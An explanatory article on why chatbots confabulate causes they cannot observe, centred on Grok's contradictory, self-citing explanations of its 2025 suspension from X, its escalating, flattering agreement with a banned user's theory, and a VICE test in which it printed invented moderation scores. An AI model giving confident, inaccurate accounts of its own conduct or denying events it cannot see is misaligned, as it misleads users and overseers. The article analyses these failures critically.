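# How chatbots explain events and decisions they cannot observe

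## What a chatbot can draw on when asked why something happened

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok answer questions in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. People ask chatbots why a government fell, why a platform closed an account, or why the chatbot itself gave a wrong answer an hour ago. The reply is a post-hoc explanation, a statement of why something happened that the model produces after the event.

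Suppose a woman who sells second-hand cameras tells a general-purpose chatbot that an online marketplace closed her account overnight, and asks why. The chatbot answers that the marketplace acted because of "repeated use of duplicate product photos" and that she has fourteen days to appeal. This may be right, but the chatbot has not seen her listings, the marketplace's records or any email from its staff. She told it only that she sells cameras and that her account was closed, so the reason and the deadline came from somewhere else.

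The answer the seller received was a confabulation, a plausible explanation that a model produces without access to the facts that would support it and without intent to deceive. An explanation is grounded when the stated cause rests on evidence the model had when it answered. If the seller had pasted in a closure notice that mentioned duplicate photos, the same answer would have been grounded. A correct guess about the photos is still a confabulation because the model had no evidence for it. A grounded explanation can also be false, for example when it faithfully repeats a mistaken news article.

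### How the answer gets written

*Large Language Models explained briefly* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024) compares how a chatbot writes a reply to finishing a damaged film script. The script shows what a person asked an AI assistant, but the assistant's reply is missing. A machine that can predict the next word of any text could fill in the reply by predicting one word, adding it to the script, and repeating with the longer script until the reply is complete.

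A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, given all the tokens so far, written P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁). *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of asking who wrote *The Origin of Species*. "Charles" is very likely, and once the model has added it to the text, "Darwin" becomes the most probable next word. The model therefore builds on its own earlier words as well as on the question. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* explains that a setting called temperature controls how far the model may depart from the most likely word, which is one reason a chatbot asked the same question twice can give two different causes.

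Once the chatbot has written "the marketplace closed your account because" in its answer to the camera seller, only a reason fits next. Some reason will have the highest probability even if the model has no information about her case.

A model's context is the text it has when it answers: hidden instructions, the conversation, and any documents or search results. Training happened earlier and set the model's weights, the numbers that turn a context into probabilities. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a prompt changes the context but not the weights. So a fact about the seller's account can reach the answer only through training or the context.

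### Four places the content can come from

Training data supplies most of what a chatbot can tell anyone about the world. For older public events, it may include the cause, if historians, courts or reporters wrote it down. For the seller, it offers only a sense of why marketplaces usually close accounts. Duplicate photos are a believable reason because sites do have rules about photos, but the chatbot invented its answer by presenting that general fact as what happened to the seller's account.

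Training data also stops at a knowledge cutoff, the date after which it contains little or nothing. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives August 2023 for Claude Opus 3 and January 2026 for Claude Fable 5, and its *Models overview* lists June 2026 for its current models. A model can also be wrong about an event shortly before its cutoff because older material on a similar theme outweighs the newer. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, reports that Anthropic had to add a sentence to Opus 4.6's instructions saying that Donald Trump was president, because the model would otherwise deny it. Trump was inaugurated in January 2025, about seven months before that model's training data ended. Willison attributes the denial to the cutoff together with older text about Trump's false claim to have won in 2020.

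The system prompt consists of instructions that the developer or operator places in the context before the user's first message. Users normally do not see it. A chatbot can draw on it to explain a cause if the operator has written the cause there, as Anthropic has done in at least one case. On June 12, 2026, the company suspended access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to comply with US export controls. It restored access on July 1. Another of its models, Claude Opus 5, has a training cutoff at the end of May, before the suspension. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), which reproduces that model's system prompt, includes a notice with the dates, the reason, and the remark that "Claude knows about them only from this notice". Willison (2026), who quoted the notice in August, thought it was meant to prevent incorrect answers. Opus 5 can use the notice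 to explain the suspension even though its training did not cover it.

The notice is also the company's own account of its suspension, and without a search the model has nothing to compare it with. A system prompt reveals what the operator chose to include, and outsiders can rarely check what that was. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version of the core prompt for its current models, used in some chats with web search off, but not the versions for chats with search on. Even so, Willison called Anthropic the only major lab to publish such prompts.

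What the user provides can be the best evidence in the context, because an error message, a closure email or a screenshot may contain the actual reason. The user's message can also contain a false premise, something untrue that a question takes for granted. AI Weirdness' *ChatGPT will apologize for anything* describes telling ChatGPT that, a month earlier, it had advised hiring a giraffe as chief executive of a startup. That conversation never happened. The user's message was the only source for the giraffe, so any apology or explanation had to build on it. More plausible premises work the same way. If the seller had asked whether a jealous competitor reported her, her question would have put that idea in the context for the rest of the conversation without adding any evidence for it.

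The last source is retrieval, which fetches web pages, posts or records into the context. Willison asked Claude for a list of its tools and got 23 names, including a web search, a page fetcher and a search through the user's past conversations. Claude had good evidence for this answer because the tool descriptions are part of its context. Judging by their names, none of the tools can open another company's moderation files. Retrieval can find a cause if somebody has recorded it where the tool can reach, but it can also bring in a page whose author was guessing. It helps only if a search runs, and in many products that depends on search routing, the automatic decision whether to search.

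### Public events, private decisions and the chatbot's own behaviour

How much these sources can help depends on where the true cause is on record.

A chatbot can usually find the record of a public event after its training cutoff by searching the open web. In the first hours, though, reporters may have established that something happened but not why. Without search, a model may have a good deal of background on the people and countries involved but no information about the event. Under its instructions, Opus 5 should neither confirm nor deny claims about later events that it cannot verify, and should point the user to web search.

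Private decisions inside an organisation are harder to explain. The reason for an account closure, a rejected job application or a refused refund lies in an internal log, an automated score or the memory of the person who decided. Search finds it only if someone has published it. Search does find the organisation's rules, but these can make a guess look well sourced. A list of permitted grounds for closure gives the answer real quotations and a real link without showing which ground applied. An operator can solve the problem by connecting its chatbot to the relevant records, but a general-purpose chatbot has no such connection to another company's marketplace.

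Asking again in different words will not help the seller either. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) put each test question to models in 30 paraphrases, with several forms of instruction and five settings for how the model picks its words. Some errors disappeared under at least one variant, which showed that the model could produce the right answer. Others persisted under every variant and proved much harder to fix. Kim and colleagues trace these to knowledge that is missing or that the model cannot access, and they count events after the cutoff among the causes. The marketplace's reason falls into the same group because it was never in the model.

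A self-explanation is a chatbot's account of why it produced an earlier output or took an earlier action. A computation caused that output, and Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes it as billions of operations for every word, following strategies that the developers find inscrutable. The chatbot's context holds no record of those operations. If the question comes in the same conversation, the context includes the transcript, which the chatbot reads much as an outsider would. In a new conversation, the transcript is also missing unless a tool fetches it.

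A user who asks "why did you write that?" may also be asking a different model from the one that wrote it. According to Opus 5's system prompt, users can switch models partway through a conversation, and a safety mechanism sometimes passes queries meant for Claude Fable 5 to Opus 5.

Search can find press coverage of a chatbot's misbehaviour, or a company statement blaming, for example, a faulty instruction. These sources are useful evidence about the incident, but they do not show what computation produced a particular sentence. Measuring how closely a chatbot's explanations of itself match that computation requires experiments in which the true cause is known.

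### Why the answer names one cause, fluently

The question "Why did they close my account?" assumes that there was a reason and that the chatbot can name it. *Confabulating instead of hallucinating in ChatGPT and generative AI errors* (2023) notes that questions asking for specifics can provoke confabulation. The actual explanation may involve a dozen weak signals, a threshold and a hurried reviewer, which would disappoint most people as an answer. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) borrows the philosopher Peter Lipton's distinction between "lovely" explanations, which are simple and satisfying, and "likely" ones, which are probably true. He argues that developers push models towards lovely explanations by training them on what people find compelling. People also like an explanation to pick out one cause from many.

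He also offers a measure of how much a reasoner is missing. Write C for the true causes and O for what the reasoner can observe. The "observability gap" is

Gap = 1 − I(O; C) / H(C)

where H(C) is the uncertainty about the causes and I(O; C) is the amount by which the observations reduce it. At 0 the observations settle the cause, and at 1 they reveal nothing about it. The bare news that an account has closed leaves the gap near 1. A closure email that states the reason honestly would bring it close to 0.

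Chacón Sartori then compared two technical tasks. In one, a language model chose compiler instructions to make programs run faster, with only coarse hardware readings to guide it. In the other, it adjusted a neural network's training, with direct measurements of how the training was going. The model had to give a reason for each choice, and he checked whether the measurements changed as the model's reason implied. They did so 41% of the time in the compiler task and 90% of the time in the training task. The reasons were equally orderly in both tasks because of the required output format.

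The compiler choices worked 72% of the time, so a successful choice was poor evidence for the explanation that came with it. In one case a program ran about 1% faster and the model's explanation was a drop in cache misses (failed lookups in the processor's fast memory), although the miss rate had hardly changed. The 49-point gap is larger than the 10 to 15 points of uncertainty he gives for the scores. But he concedes that the two tasks differ in more than visibility, so the gap can't be attributed to visibility alone. The wording of the explanations gave readers no warning. A chatbot's fluency comes from training on text and doesn't depend on whether it has the facts.

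### Disputed words, calibration and abstention

Scholars disagree about what to call these failures. Kim and colleagues use "hallucination" for any confident error and "confabulation" for the stubborn kind, while philosophers writing in *Scientific American* prefer "bullshit" in Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech without concern for whether it is true. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, reject all three terms as misleading metaphors from human psychology. They object to "confabulation" in particular because a chatbot has no personal past to misremember. That objection is strong against the clinical sense of the word but weaker against a definition that mentions only missing facts and the absence of intent.

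A better answer would involve calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the statements prove true. Of all the explanations a well-calibrated chatbot gives with 80% confidence, about 80% turn out to be correct. A chatbot can be accurate overall without being well calibrated. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 was more accurate than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but hallucinated factual claims slightly more often. The company also found "a surprising number of cases" in which Opus 5 stated an answer confidently although it was unsure.

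Abstention means declining to answer because the evidence does not support an answer. Models can do this, and at least one seems to do it by default. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* reports that Claude declines to speculate unless something inhibits that default. Developers can also explicitly instruct a model to abstain. The Opus 5 prompt has the model say it doesn't know when asked about a user's Claude account and refer the user to Anthropic's support site.

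A chatbot that abstains can still give a useful reply. The camera seller's chatbot could have told her that it had no access to the marketplace's decision, listed a few common reasons for closure as possibilities, and suggested that she look for an email from the marketplace or ask its support staff why.

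## Grok explains its own suspension from X, August 2025

xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, makes the chatbot Grok and runs it inside X, the social network that Musk also owns. Users who tag the account @grok in a public post get a public reply. On Monday, August 11, 2025, X suspended that account for less than half an hour. Once it was back, users asked what had happened, and Grok gave at least half a dozen different reasons, along with several assurances that nothing had happened at all. Like the camera seller's question, theirs was about a private decision to close an account. This time the chatbot's guesses were public, so reporters could lay them side by side.

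### Twenty minutes offline

That afternoon, Grok's page showed X's standard suspension notice, "X suspends accounts which violate X rules" (Mediaite, *Elon Musk’s Chatbot Grok Says It Was Suspended*). The notice didn't specify a rule or a post. The Daily Beast's *X Suspends Elon’s Chatbot After Grok Spews Hate Speech Again* reports that it stayed up for around 20 minutes, while Gizmodo (2025), relying on users, reports that the suspension lasted under 30. The account then posted, "Zup beaches, I'm back and more based than ever!"

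*Grok Pulled Offline, Then Reappears. Did Israel-Gaza Comments Spark It?* (Rizwan, 2025) reports that Grok first dismissed a screenshot of the suspension notice as a fake. When a user asked whether the suspension was real, it replied that it was "fully operational and unsuspended on X" and that the rumour was probably misinformation. *Grok Offers Bizarre Explanations for Why It Was Deactivated* (Al-Sibai) quotes a reply in which Grok said that if X had suspended the account, "I couldn't reply to you!" The reply showed that the account was active at that moment, but users were asking about a suspension that had already ended.

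In one denial that NDTV (2025) reproduced, Grok wrote that the screenshot was fake and stemmed from "a July 2025 glitch" in which it had posted offensive content. Grok had posted antisemitic content that July, and xAI had apologised for it, but the screenshot showed a different event.

### The reasons Grok gave

The most widely repeated explanation was that Grok had been suspended for stating that Israel and the United States were committing genocide in Gaza. It appeared in a post stamped 7:14 p.m., which The New Republic (2025) reproduced with a count of 110,900 views. The post cited the International Court of Justice, UN experts, Amnesty International and the Israeli rights group B'Tselem. None of these bodies had any information about why X suspended the account, so citing them on the war made the explanation look better supported than it was.

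In other replies, Grok still blamed its Gaza posts but also described how they had led to the suspension. In one, quoted in Daily Sabah's *xAI's chatbot Grok shut down briefly after Gaza genocide post* (2025), it described "an automated flag" on a response that cited court reports. In another, it suggested that users had reported the posts en masse. Some replies didn't mention Gaza. In English, Grok blamed responses that people saw as antisemitic. In French, according to Rizwan, it wrote that it had quoted American homicide statistics by race and that users had mass-reported them. In Portuguese, it suggested "bugs or mass reports". AFP's *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* (2025) reports that Grok also blamed incorrect answers that users had flagged to X.

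Grok gave an AFP reporter a fuller explanation. It wrote that a July update had loosened its filters, which led it to answer bluntly on Gaza and triggered flags for hate speech, and that xAI had since adjusted its settings. It added, "Musk and xAI are censoring me." In a reply to another user, it wrote that xAI had deleted the offending posts and added safeguards. Some of Grok's answers thus described a company response as well as a cause, and the company confirmed neither.

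Mediaite noted that the account's last post before its return was a reply to a pornographic account, so adult content was another possible cause. The Deep Dive's *Musk’s AI Chatbot Grok Briefly Suspended From X Platform* mentions screenshots of a deleted Sunday post in which Grok called President Trump "the most notorious criminal" in Washington. Any of these could have triggered a moderation system, but none of the reports establishes that one did.

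In a reply to one of the Gaza posts, Musk wrote that the suspension was "just a dumb error" and that "Grok doesn't actually know ..." xAI pointed to that reply when The Daily Beast asked for comment. X did not immediately respond to questions from AFP or Gizmodo. NDTV also reports that Musk blamed internal misunderstandings at the two companies, but it does not quote him saying so. Neither company appears to have published a fuller account since.

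Musk was in a position to find out why the account was suspended, but he also had an interest in playing the matter down, and his phrase "dumb error" doesn't identify who or what erred. A filter that wrongly flagged a post about Gaza would fit that description, so the explanation Grok gave most often may have been partly right. It was still a confabulation unless Grok had some record of the decision, which is hard to believe because its answers were incompatible with each other.

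### Why the answers contradicted each other

Grok's replies are better read as separate answers than as one speaker's changing story, because each exchange on X gives the model its own context. A reply to one user has no built-in connection to the reply another user received a minute earlier. The model also samples its words, so even identical questions can produce different reasons for the suspension.

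A made-up example shows how much disagreement sampling can produce by itself. Suppose Grok names one of four reasons with these probabilities: remarks about Gaza 40%, reports from users 25%, a platform error 20%, and some other breach of the rules 15%. The figures are purely illustrative. Two independent replies agree when both name Gaza, or both name user reports, and so on:

0.40² + 0.25² + 0.20² + 0.15² = 0.285

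Two users who ask the same question get the same reason only 28.5% of the time. If three users ask, there is about a one in three chance that they all get different reasons and a 9% chance that they all get the same one.

xAI could remove the disagreement by having Grok always name the likeliest reason. Assume that the four percentages are also the true chances of each reason, given everything anyone outside the company knows. Grok would then blame Gaza every time, and over many such cases it would be right 40% of the time. No other way of naming a single reason does better on that evidence. Sampling does worse, at 28.5%, but a perfectly consistent Grok would still be wrong in most cases. A user who asked it five times to make sure would learn nothing from hearing the same answer five times.

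The wording of the question may also have mattered. The Daily Beast reports that a user who asked why X had taken the account down was told "inappropriate posts", while a user who asked whether the suspension had really happened was told "No, it's not true." Asking why presupposes the suspension and leaves only the cause to fill in, whereas asking whether it happened leaves room for a denial. Two exchanges can't prove that the wording made the difference, since sampling might have produced the same pair. Sampling might also explain the differences between languages, although asking in French also changes the context and probably changes which posts a search returns.

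Search was another source of variation. elifuzz (2026), an unofficial collection of chatbot prompts, contains a Grok prompt dated February 2026 that lists tools for searching the web and X. The keyword search on X returns three posts unless the model sets a higher limit, and ranks them by "Top" rather than by date. A second tool searches posts by meaning. It can exclude particular accounts but excludes none by default, so its results can include Grok's own posts.

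If the tools worked in a similar way six months earlier, a search on the evening of August 11 would mostly have found people speculating. Once Musk had replied, his post was there too, among jokes, screenshots and theories about Gaza. Only xAI could say which of Grok's replies involved a search and what it found. An older prompt in the same collection, from the time of Grok 4, also describes Grok's knowledge as "continuously updated" with "no strict knowledge cutoff". A model with that line in its context has less reason to answer that it cannot know about something that happened an hour ago.

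Retrieval can make answers agree more often without making them much more accurate. In the illustrative example, suppose the Gaza theory goes viral and searches keep finding it, so that 70% of replies give Gaza as the reason and 10% give each of the other reasons. Two replies agree 52% of the time. Nobody has learned anything new about the suspension, so the chance that Gaza was the cause is still 40%. The replies are right 34% of the time, a small gain that comes only from giving the most likely reason more often.

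### A deleted guess returns as evidence

The day after the suspension, or soon after, Grok was citing itself. The Hill's *Grok account briefly suspended on X* (2025) printed a statement that the chatbot gave when asked about its removal. Grok first wrote that the reason "remains unclear" because neither X nor xAI had issued an official statement, which would have been a sound abstention if it had stopped there.

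However, the statement then said that "Grok itself claimed in now-deleted posts" that its comments on Gaza had led to the suspension. The last sentence dropped that attribution and said, "These posts were flagged for violating X's hateful conduct rules." Within three sentences, the statement had gone from treating the cause as unknown to reporting Grok's claim about it, and then to presenting that claim as a fact about X's moderation.

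The Deep Dive reports that Grok posted several explanations after its reinstatement, including the one about Gaza, and that these posts later disappeared. The "now-deleted posts" cited in the statement to The Hill could therefore show only that Grok had earlier offered this explanation, not that X had taken down offending remarks. Al-Sibai looked for the original remark about Gaza and could not find it. Such remarks may well have existed, since The New Arab's *Grok suspended on X over posts accusing Israel of Gaza genocide* (2025) reports that Grok had called the war a genocide in replies to several users before the suspension.

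Probably, one reply guessed that Gaza was the reason for the suspension, users shared it, reporters wrote about it, and a later search or a post in the thread put the guess, attributed to Grok, into the context for a new reply. Grok's use of the third person ("Grok itself claimed") fits this explanation, since it reads like a summary of coverage.

Grok used its earlier posts about the suspension as evidence in one conversation and disowned some of them as errors in another. eKantipur's *X suspended Groke* (2025) describes a later reply in which Grok said it had given conflicting reasons and listed some of them. That reply was grounded as a report of what the account had posted. The New Republic describes an exchange with the journalist Chris Brunet in which Grok wrote that Israel was not committing genocide and disowned its posts blaming the suspension on Gaza.

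Some news coverage repeated Grok's guess as fact. Mediaite's headline attributed the claim to Grok, but The New Arab's gave Gaza as the reason outright. Gizmodo's article appears to credit X with the phrase "inappropriate posts", although the only source it quotes using those words is Grok. Later, IBTimes UK's *Did Elon Musk Pause Grok AI* stated that the remarks about Gaza "triggered" the suspension, while also mentioning that Musk had dismissed the suspension as an error. A chatbot that searches for the cause today can find articles that seem to confirm one another, even though several of them are based on the same replies from Grok.

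### xAI had already told Grok not to look itself up

xAI knew before August that searching for information about Grok could go wrong. Willison (2025) quotes a company statement of July 15 about two faults in Grok 4. Users had asked the model for its surname. It had none, so it searched the internet and found a viral meme in which it called itself "MechaHitler", a name from the antisemitic posts earlier that month. Users had also asked "What do you think?", and the model had reasoned that it should look up what xAI or Musk thought. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) notes that it did this especially on controversial subjects.

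xAI changed the system prompts and published the changes. One new line required Grok's responses to come from its "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or "past Grok". Another covered questions about Grok's "identity, behavior, or preferences". For these, it declared that third-party sources on the web and X "cannot be trusted", and instructed the model to trust its own knowledge and avoid searching. xAI later added the words "even when asked".

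This instruction is a reasonable fix for the surname problem, because a company can decide what its chatbot is called and train it accordingly, but it does not suit a suspension. If a question about the suspension counts as one about Grok's behaviour, the model must answer from its own knowledge, which contains nothing about that afternoon. If it doesn't count, the model searches and finds speculation, some of it Grok's own. The best available evidence was Musk's post on X, and a model that followed the instruction strictly would not have looked for it. A more useful rule would have told Grok to search for statements by X, xAI or Musk, attribute whatever it found, and otherwise answer that the reason was unknown.

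It is also uncertain which instructions the @grok account was running on. In July 2025, Willison pointed out that xAI had blamed the antisemitic posts partly on a system prompt line missing from its published prompt history. He called the company's manual process for publishing prompts inadequate. The published lines show what xAI wanted at the time, but they may not match what was in the model's context on August 11.

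By February 2026 the prompt in elifuzz's collection had a narrower version of the rule. This version bars Grok from relying on "past Grok responses" when a user asks for its personal opinion on a politically contentious topic that needs no search. Why X suspended the account is a factual question, so the rule would not stop Grok from citing an old guess. But the prompt also contains a general instruction to acknowledge uncertainty.

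### A status page with no incident, August 2026

A year later, on August 20, 2026, TechCrunch reported that Grok was giving some users strings of unrelated words instead of answers. Gizmodo's *Grok Is Having a Hard Time*, which relays the report, describes a user who asked for a PDF and received text beginning "match it without and your they and two for planets". Another user found that Grok's source links led to sites about reinforcement learning research. Users first noticed the problem on August 19 in a version called Grok Lite. TechCrunch could not reproduce it.

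Replying to one complaint on X, the @grok account called the output "a rare temporary generation glitch", according to The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026). It cited xAI's status page, which showed all services "fully operational with no incidents", and advised the user to start a fresh chat or regenerate the answer, adding that the problem usually cleared right away.

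Unlike the Gaza explanations, this reply referred to a relevant page that anyone could check. But the page listed no incident, so it gave no cause for the fault. At most, it shows that xAI had not yet recorded a fault that users were already seeing. "Generation glitch" only restates that the text came out wrong, and nothing on the page supported the word "rare". The advice held up only in part, since The American Bazaar reports that some users still saw gibberish after refreshing the page.

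The account was also describing trouble in a different part of the service. Begeek's *Grok déraille chez certains utilisateurs et génère du charabia* (2026) reports that the fault seemed confined to requests made directly on Grok.com, while the account on X worked normally. The coverage centres on this one reply, so we can't tell whether @grok would have given other users a different cause.

Gizmodo presented the reply as a chatbot's answer and compared asking a chatbot about its malfunction to "asking a dog to do math". The American Bazaar presented the same words as a company statement. Begeek attributed them to the Grok account in one paragraph, but the heading above it stated that xAI had acknowledged the problem. According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Grok Chatbot Malfunctions, Sends Gibberish Responses to Users* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, xAI acknowledged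 a temporary bug and the problem "has since been resolved". The entry may be based on the same reply, but the summary gives no source for the acknowledgement.

Readers can understandably confuse xAI's statements with Grok's automated replies, because both appear under the same account. Gold reports in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts* that the company posted its July 2025 apology from Grok's official X account. The apology described a system update and how long it had been active, which the company could take from its own records. Readers have to judge from a post's form whether anyone at xAI wrote it. The August 2026 reply answered a single user's complaint and relied on a public web page, which suggests that the chatbot wrote it, but the coverage doesn't confirm this.

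## Users ask a chatbot why a platform banned them

In November 2024, X permanently suspended Cathy Vogan, a filmmaker who produces the webcast CN Live! for the news site Consortium News. Her account was fifteen years old and held nearly 3,000 films and images. X never told her which rule she had broken, and her appeals brought only automated acknowledgements. *X Made Me Dark*, which Vogan published in April 2025, contains a long conversation in which she asked Grok why she had been suspended. She and Grok built a single explanation together. Vogan had only that conversation to go on, whereas reporters compared several of Grok's public replies about its own suspension that August.

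### From a question about copied messages to a cause

Vogan, whom X had suspended, first asked Grok whether someone who sends several direct messages quickly, copying and pasting with keyboard shortcuts, could look like a bot. Grok replied that this "absolutely could" happen, which is a fair answer to a general question. It named X's rule against platform manipulation and spam, mentioned that Twitter had once capped direct messages at around 1,000 a day, and asked how many she had sent and whether they were identical.

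She answered, "That seems to be why my account got suspended." She had changed "could" to "seems" herself. But she had written to only about ten people, all close contacts. She also said that for two weeks before the ban, X had repeatedly asked her to prove that she was human, then reported a "technical issue" each time she tried to get back in. Other users could see a notice about "unusual activity" on her account.

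Ten messages is one per cent of the old daily cap, and Grok acknowledged that so few shouldn't intuitively trigger a suspension. It wrote that "without specifics from them, it's hard to pin down". (It also said she had mentioned the cap, although Grok had brought it up.) But later in the same reply, it wrote that if the messages were the cause, X's systems must be hypersensitive or misfiring, "possibly due to overzealous bot-detection tweaks post-Musk".

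The small number of messages had been evidence against the theory, but it became evidence for a revised version in which the filter was unusually sensitive. No count could disprove that version, because a smaller number of messages would only imply a more sensitive filter.

Vogan thanked Grok, called it her only friend on X, and wrote that it did seem "overzealous bot-detection tweaks" had brought down her account. She was repeating Grok's phrase but left out its "possibly". Grok's next reply contained its best hedge, "if that's even the real trigger", but also the words "bot-detection gone haywire, as we suspect". The "we" made it sound as if Grok had evidence of its own, when all the evidence about her account had come from Vogan. Grok also wrote that she had been up all night editing a report before she sent a link to ten colleagues. Nothing earlier in the published exchange mentions this.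 Vogan may have cut the passage where she told Grok about it, or Grok may have made it up.

Towards the end she suggested again that an over-zealous gatekeeping system was "possibly" to blame. Grok told her she was "spot-on" and wrote that the tweak, "likely meant to snag bots, snared you instead". By then Grok expressed doubt only about what X had meant the tweak to do.

Grok's account of X's intentions also changed, without any new information about X's motives. It first described a misfiring system, not deliberate targeting. When Vogan reported that her home feed had disappeared, Grok wrote that the loss "feels intentional", and a little later it referred to "X's attempt to ghost you". Vogan said she didn't think X had done it deliberately, and Grok immediately agreed.

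### What the explanation rested on

| Statement in the conversation | Basis |
|---|---|
| X forbids platform manipulation and spam | X's public rules |
| Twitter once capped direct messages at about 1,000 a day | Older public information, as Grok recalled it |
| X suspended 5.3 million accounts in the first half of 2024 | X's transparency report |
| Vogan sent about ten messages and got stuck in a loop of human checks | Vogan's own account |
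| X made its bot detection too strict after Musk took over | Nothing cited; Grok at first wrote "possibly" |
| X may wipe a flagged account's content automatically to reduce risk | Nothing cited; Grok called it "one theory" |
| X ignores appeals because it has too many or too few staff to read them | Nothing cited; Grok wrote "likely" |
| A change to the bot filter caught Vogan's account | Inference from the rows above |

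Vogan's description of what happened is more useful than X's public rules, which apply to every user. The repeated human checks suggest that an automated system had flagged her account, and they are better evidence for the bot theory than the ten messages. But a stranger trying to log in as her might have triggered the same checks, and a software fault could have made them repeat. In the comments under the article, one reader who develops software thought the trouble sounded like bugs, while another thought X was quietly removing left-wing accounts.

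Bot detection may well have been the cause. Grok helped Vogan think through her situation when it offered this as one possibility and reminded her that only X had the specifics. Grok's later statement that the tweak had "snared" her was a confabulation, even if it is true.

Vogan writes in her introduction to the published conversation that she hasn't "got a clue" why X suspended her, though the line under the headline says that Grok "sheds light" on it. Grok had put together its theory about X's filters without seeing any records, but at least one reader used it to explain a decision by another company. This person had lost a Facebook account and commented, "now I understand why I have been suspended", pointing to a habit of quickly sharing articles with about ten community groups.

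Grok's practical advice was more reliable, because it did not depend on why she was banned. Grok told her to keep appealing, save screenshots and emails, and seek attention on other platforms.

### Secret scores that Grok would print on request

Some users want to know why X seems to be hiding their posts. In January 2026, a group of them believed they had found a way to make Grok print X's internal file on any account. According to VICE's *Has Grok Been Tricked Into Revealing What It Really Thinks*, they asked Grok for a field named "Semantic_Contextual_Scoring_OHI_V3". Grok answered in JSON, a data-exchange format. The output included a "hidden_reputation_score" and a rating, from "None" to "Extreme", of how severely X was suppressing the account's reach. It also listed paying subscribers, some of them supposedly throttled.

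VICE then made up its own field, "Comparative_Reach_Dynamics_SAP_V4", and asked Grok for it. Grok returned a similar block of moderation data. When VICE asked what SAP stood for, Grok answered "Signal-Amplified Projection".

The question used a technical name for a field that VICE had just invented. X's database could hardly have contained that field, so Grok must have made up the answer. This shows that Grok will produce convincing scores whether or not a field exists, so the scores are not evidence that it does. The first field could still have been real.

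VICE also raised the possibility of a "double bluff", in which Grok pretends to hallucinate to cover its tracks. No test could count against this explanation, because it would fit any result.

The reports read like summaries of public posts. The one on the actor Danny DeVito covers turtle feeding and his love of sandwiches, and another is presented as an assessment "based on observed patterns". X had not said whether any of the data was real. By the time VICE published, Grok was telling users that the first prompt did not return internal moderation data. Grok could have based that denial on a list of its tools, if its context included one and none of the tools reached X's moderation systems, but otherwise the denial was another guess.

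An answer drawn from X's records would contain something that the user could check and that Grok could not have learned from public posts or from the user, such as the exact time of an enforcement action or a case number that matches an email from X. A request for an invented field would return an error, and the values would change when X lifted a restriction.

A stricter test would mix accounts whose restrictions X had disclosed privately to their owners with similar unrestricted accounts, and see whether Grok could tell them apart better than a person reading the same posts. Nothing in Vogan's conversation would pass even the first of these checks. She had supplied the details about her suspension that she could verify.

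### Two mistaken bans that the companies later explained

X has never told Vogan the cause, so Grok's explanation can't be compared with it. In two incidents in 2026, the company did eventually give an explanation, which can be compared with what people had suspected. The incidents show how badly the clues available to outsiders can mislead them. They don't show how often chatbots get such questions wrong, because the suspicions came from users and other developers.

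On June 5, 2026, OpenAI banned a number of ChatGPT users, many of whom used Codex, its coding agent. It notified them that "recent activity violated our Terms and Usage Policies". On the company's forum, in the thread *Codex Account Just Got Banned*, alexc1986 mentioned stress-testing some home-made apps and having both a personal and a business account. Another user in the thread ruled out account sharing, automation, disputed payments and attempts to get around safety systems. In a separate thread, *OpenAI False Ban on June 7, Appeal Denied on June 9*, a forum member wondered whether OpenAI had caught people exceeding their Codex limits.

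OpenAI then wrote on its status page that "an issue" had caused it to suspend some accounts incorrectly. Pingoru's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), which copies the updates with their times, lists this one at 15:19 UTC, nearly two hours after the company began investigating. A chatbot with web search could have found the update from then on. Before that, the only official reason these users had was the one in the ban notice, which was false. A chatbot that read the notice and answered that the user had broken OpenAI's rules would have been wrong, even though its answer was based on the notice.

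The best guess in the first thread came from a user who had received the same email at the same time as someone doing the same kind of work, and who wrote that this "cant be a coincidence". The inference relied on information about other people's bans, which a chatbot advising one person has only if that person mentions them or a search finds them.

Even after OpenAI's admission, some cases remained unclear. In *Account Suspension Appeal*, Kanon0917 reported a ban at 17:53 UTC on June 5 and argued that it looked exactly like the same glitch. OpenAI had already marked the incident resolved once, at 16:09, but it was still finding affected accounts at 21:19 and did not close the incident until the next morning. The timing is therefore consistent with the glitch but doesn't prove it was the cause. OpenAI's support staff moved the case to a private ticket, so the public thread has no answer.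 A chatbot that attributed this ban to the glitch would have had much better evidence than Grok had about Vogan, but it would still have been applying a general announcement to an account it could not see. OpenAI also didn't say on its page what the "issue" was, so even users who got their accounts back learned only that the ban had been an error.

In the second incident, on November 28, 2026, a developer called Noah posted that Google had disabled his account. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) reports that he had been completing an identity check required by Antigravity, Google's coding app. Many developers concluded that if they paid for Gemini, they could lose their email, photos and everything else tied to a Google account. They had some grounds for worry, because Antigravity's terms let Google cut off people who route their logins through outside coding tools. But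 those terms concern access to Antigravity and a related Gemini tool, not the whole Google account.

Google restored the account within a day. It then said the ban had been its mistake and had "nothing to do with AI usage", and blamed automated systems that look for hijacked accounts and occasionally raise false alarms. Google had a commercial reason to distance Gemini from the ban. In Sharma's report of the statement, Google also does not say what set off the alarm. If it was the identity check, Antigravity had played a part, as the developers thought, although they were wrong about the rule.

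People can build a shared explanation out of fragments without a chatbot's help. As Noah's complaint spread, people mixed it up with one from another developer, Ed Andersen, who wrote that Google had frozen his payments account because he bought fried chicken with his phone, and that this had stopped his advertising income. Andersen didn't say he had lost his whole Google account, but Elon Musk responded as if he had, in a reply that was widely shared.

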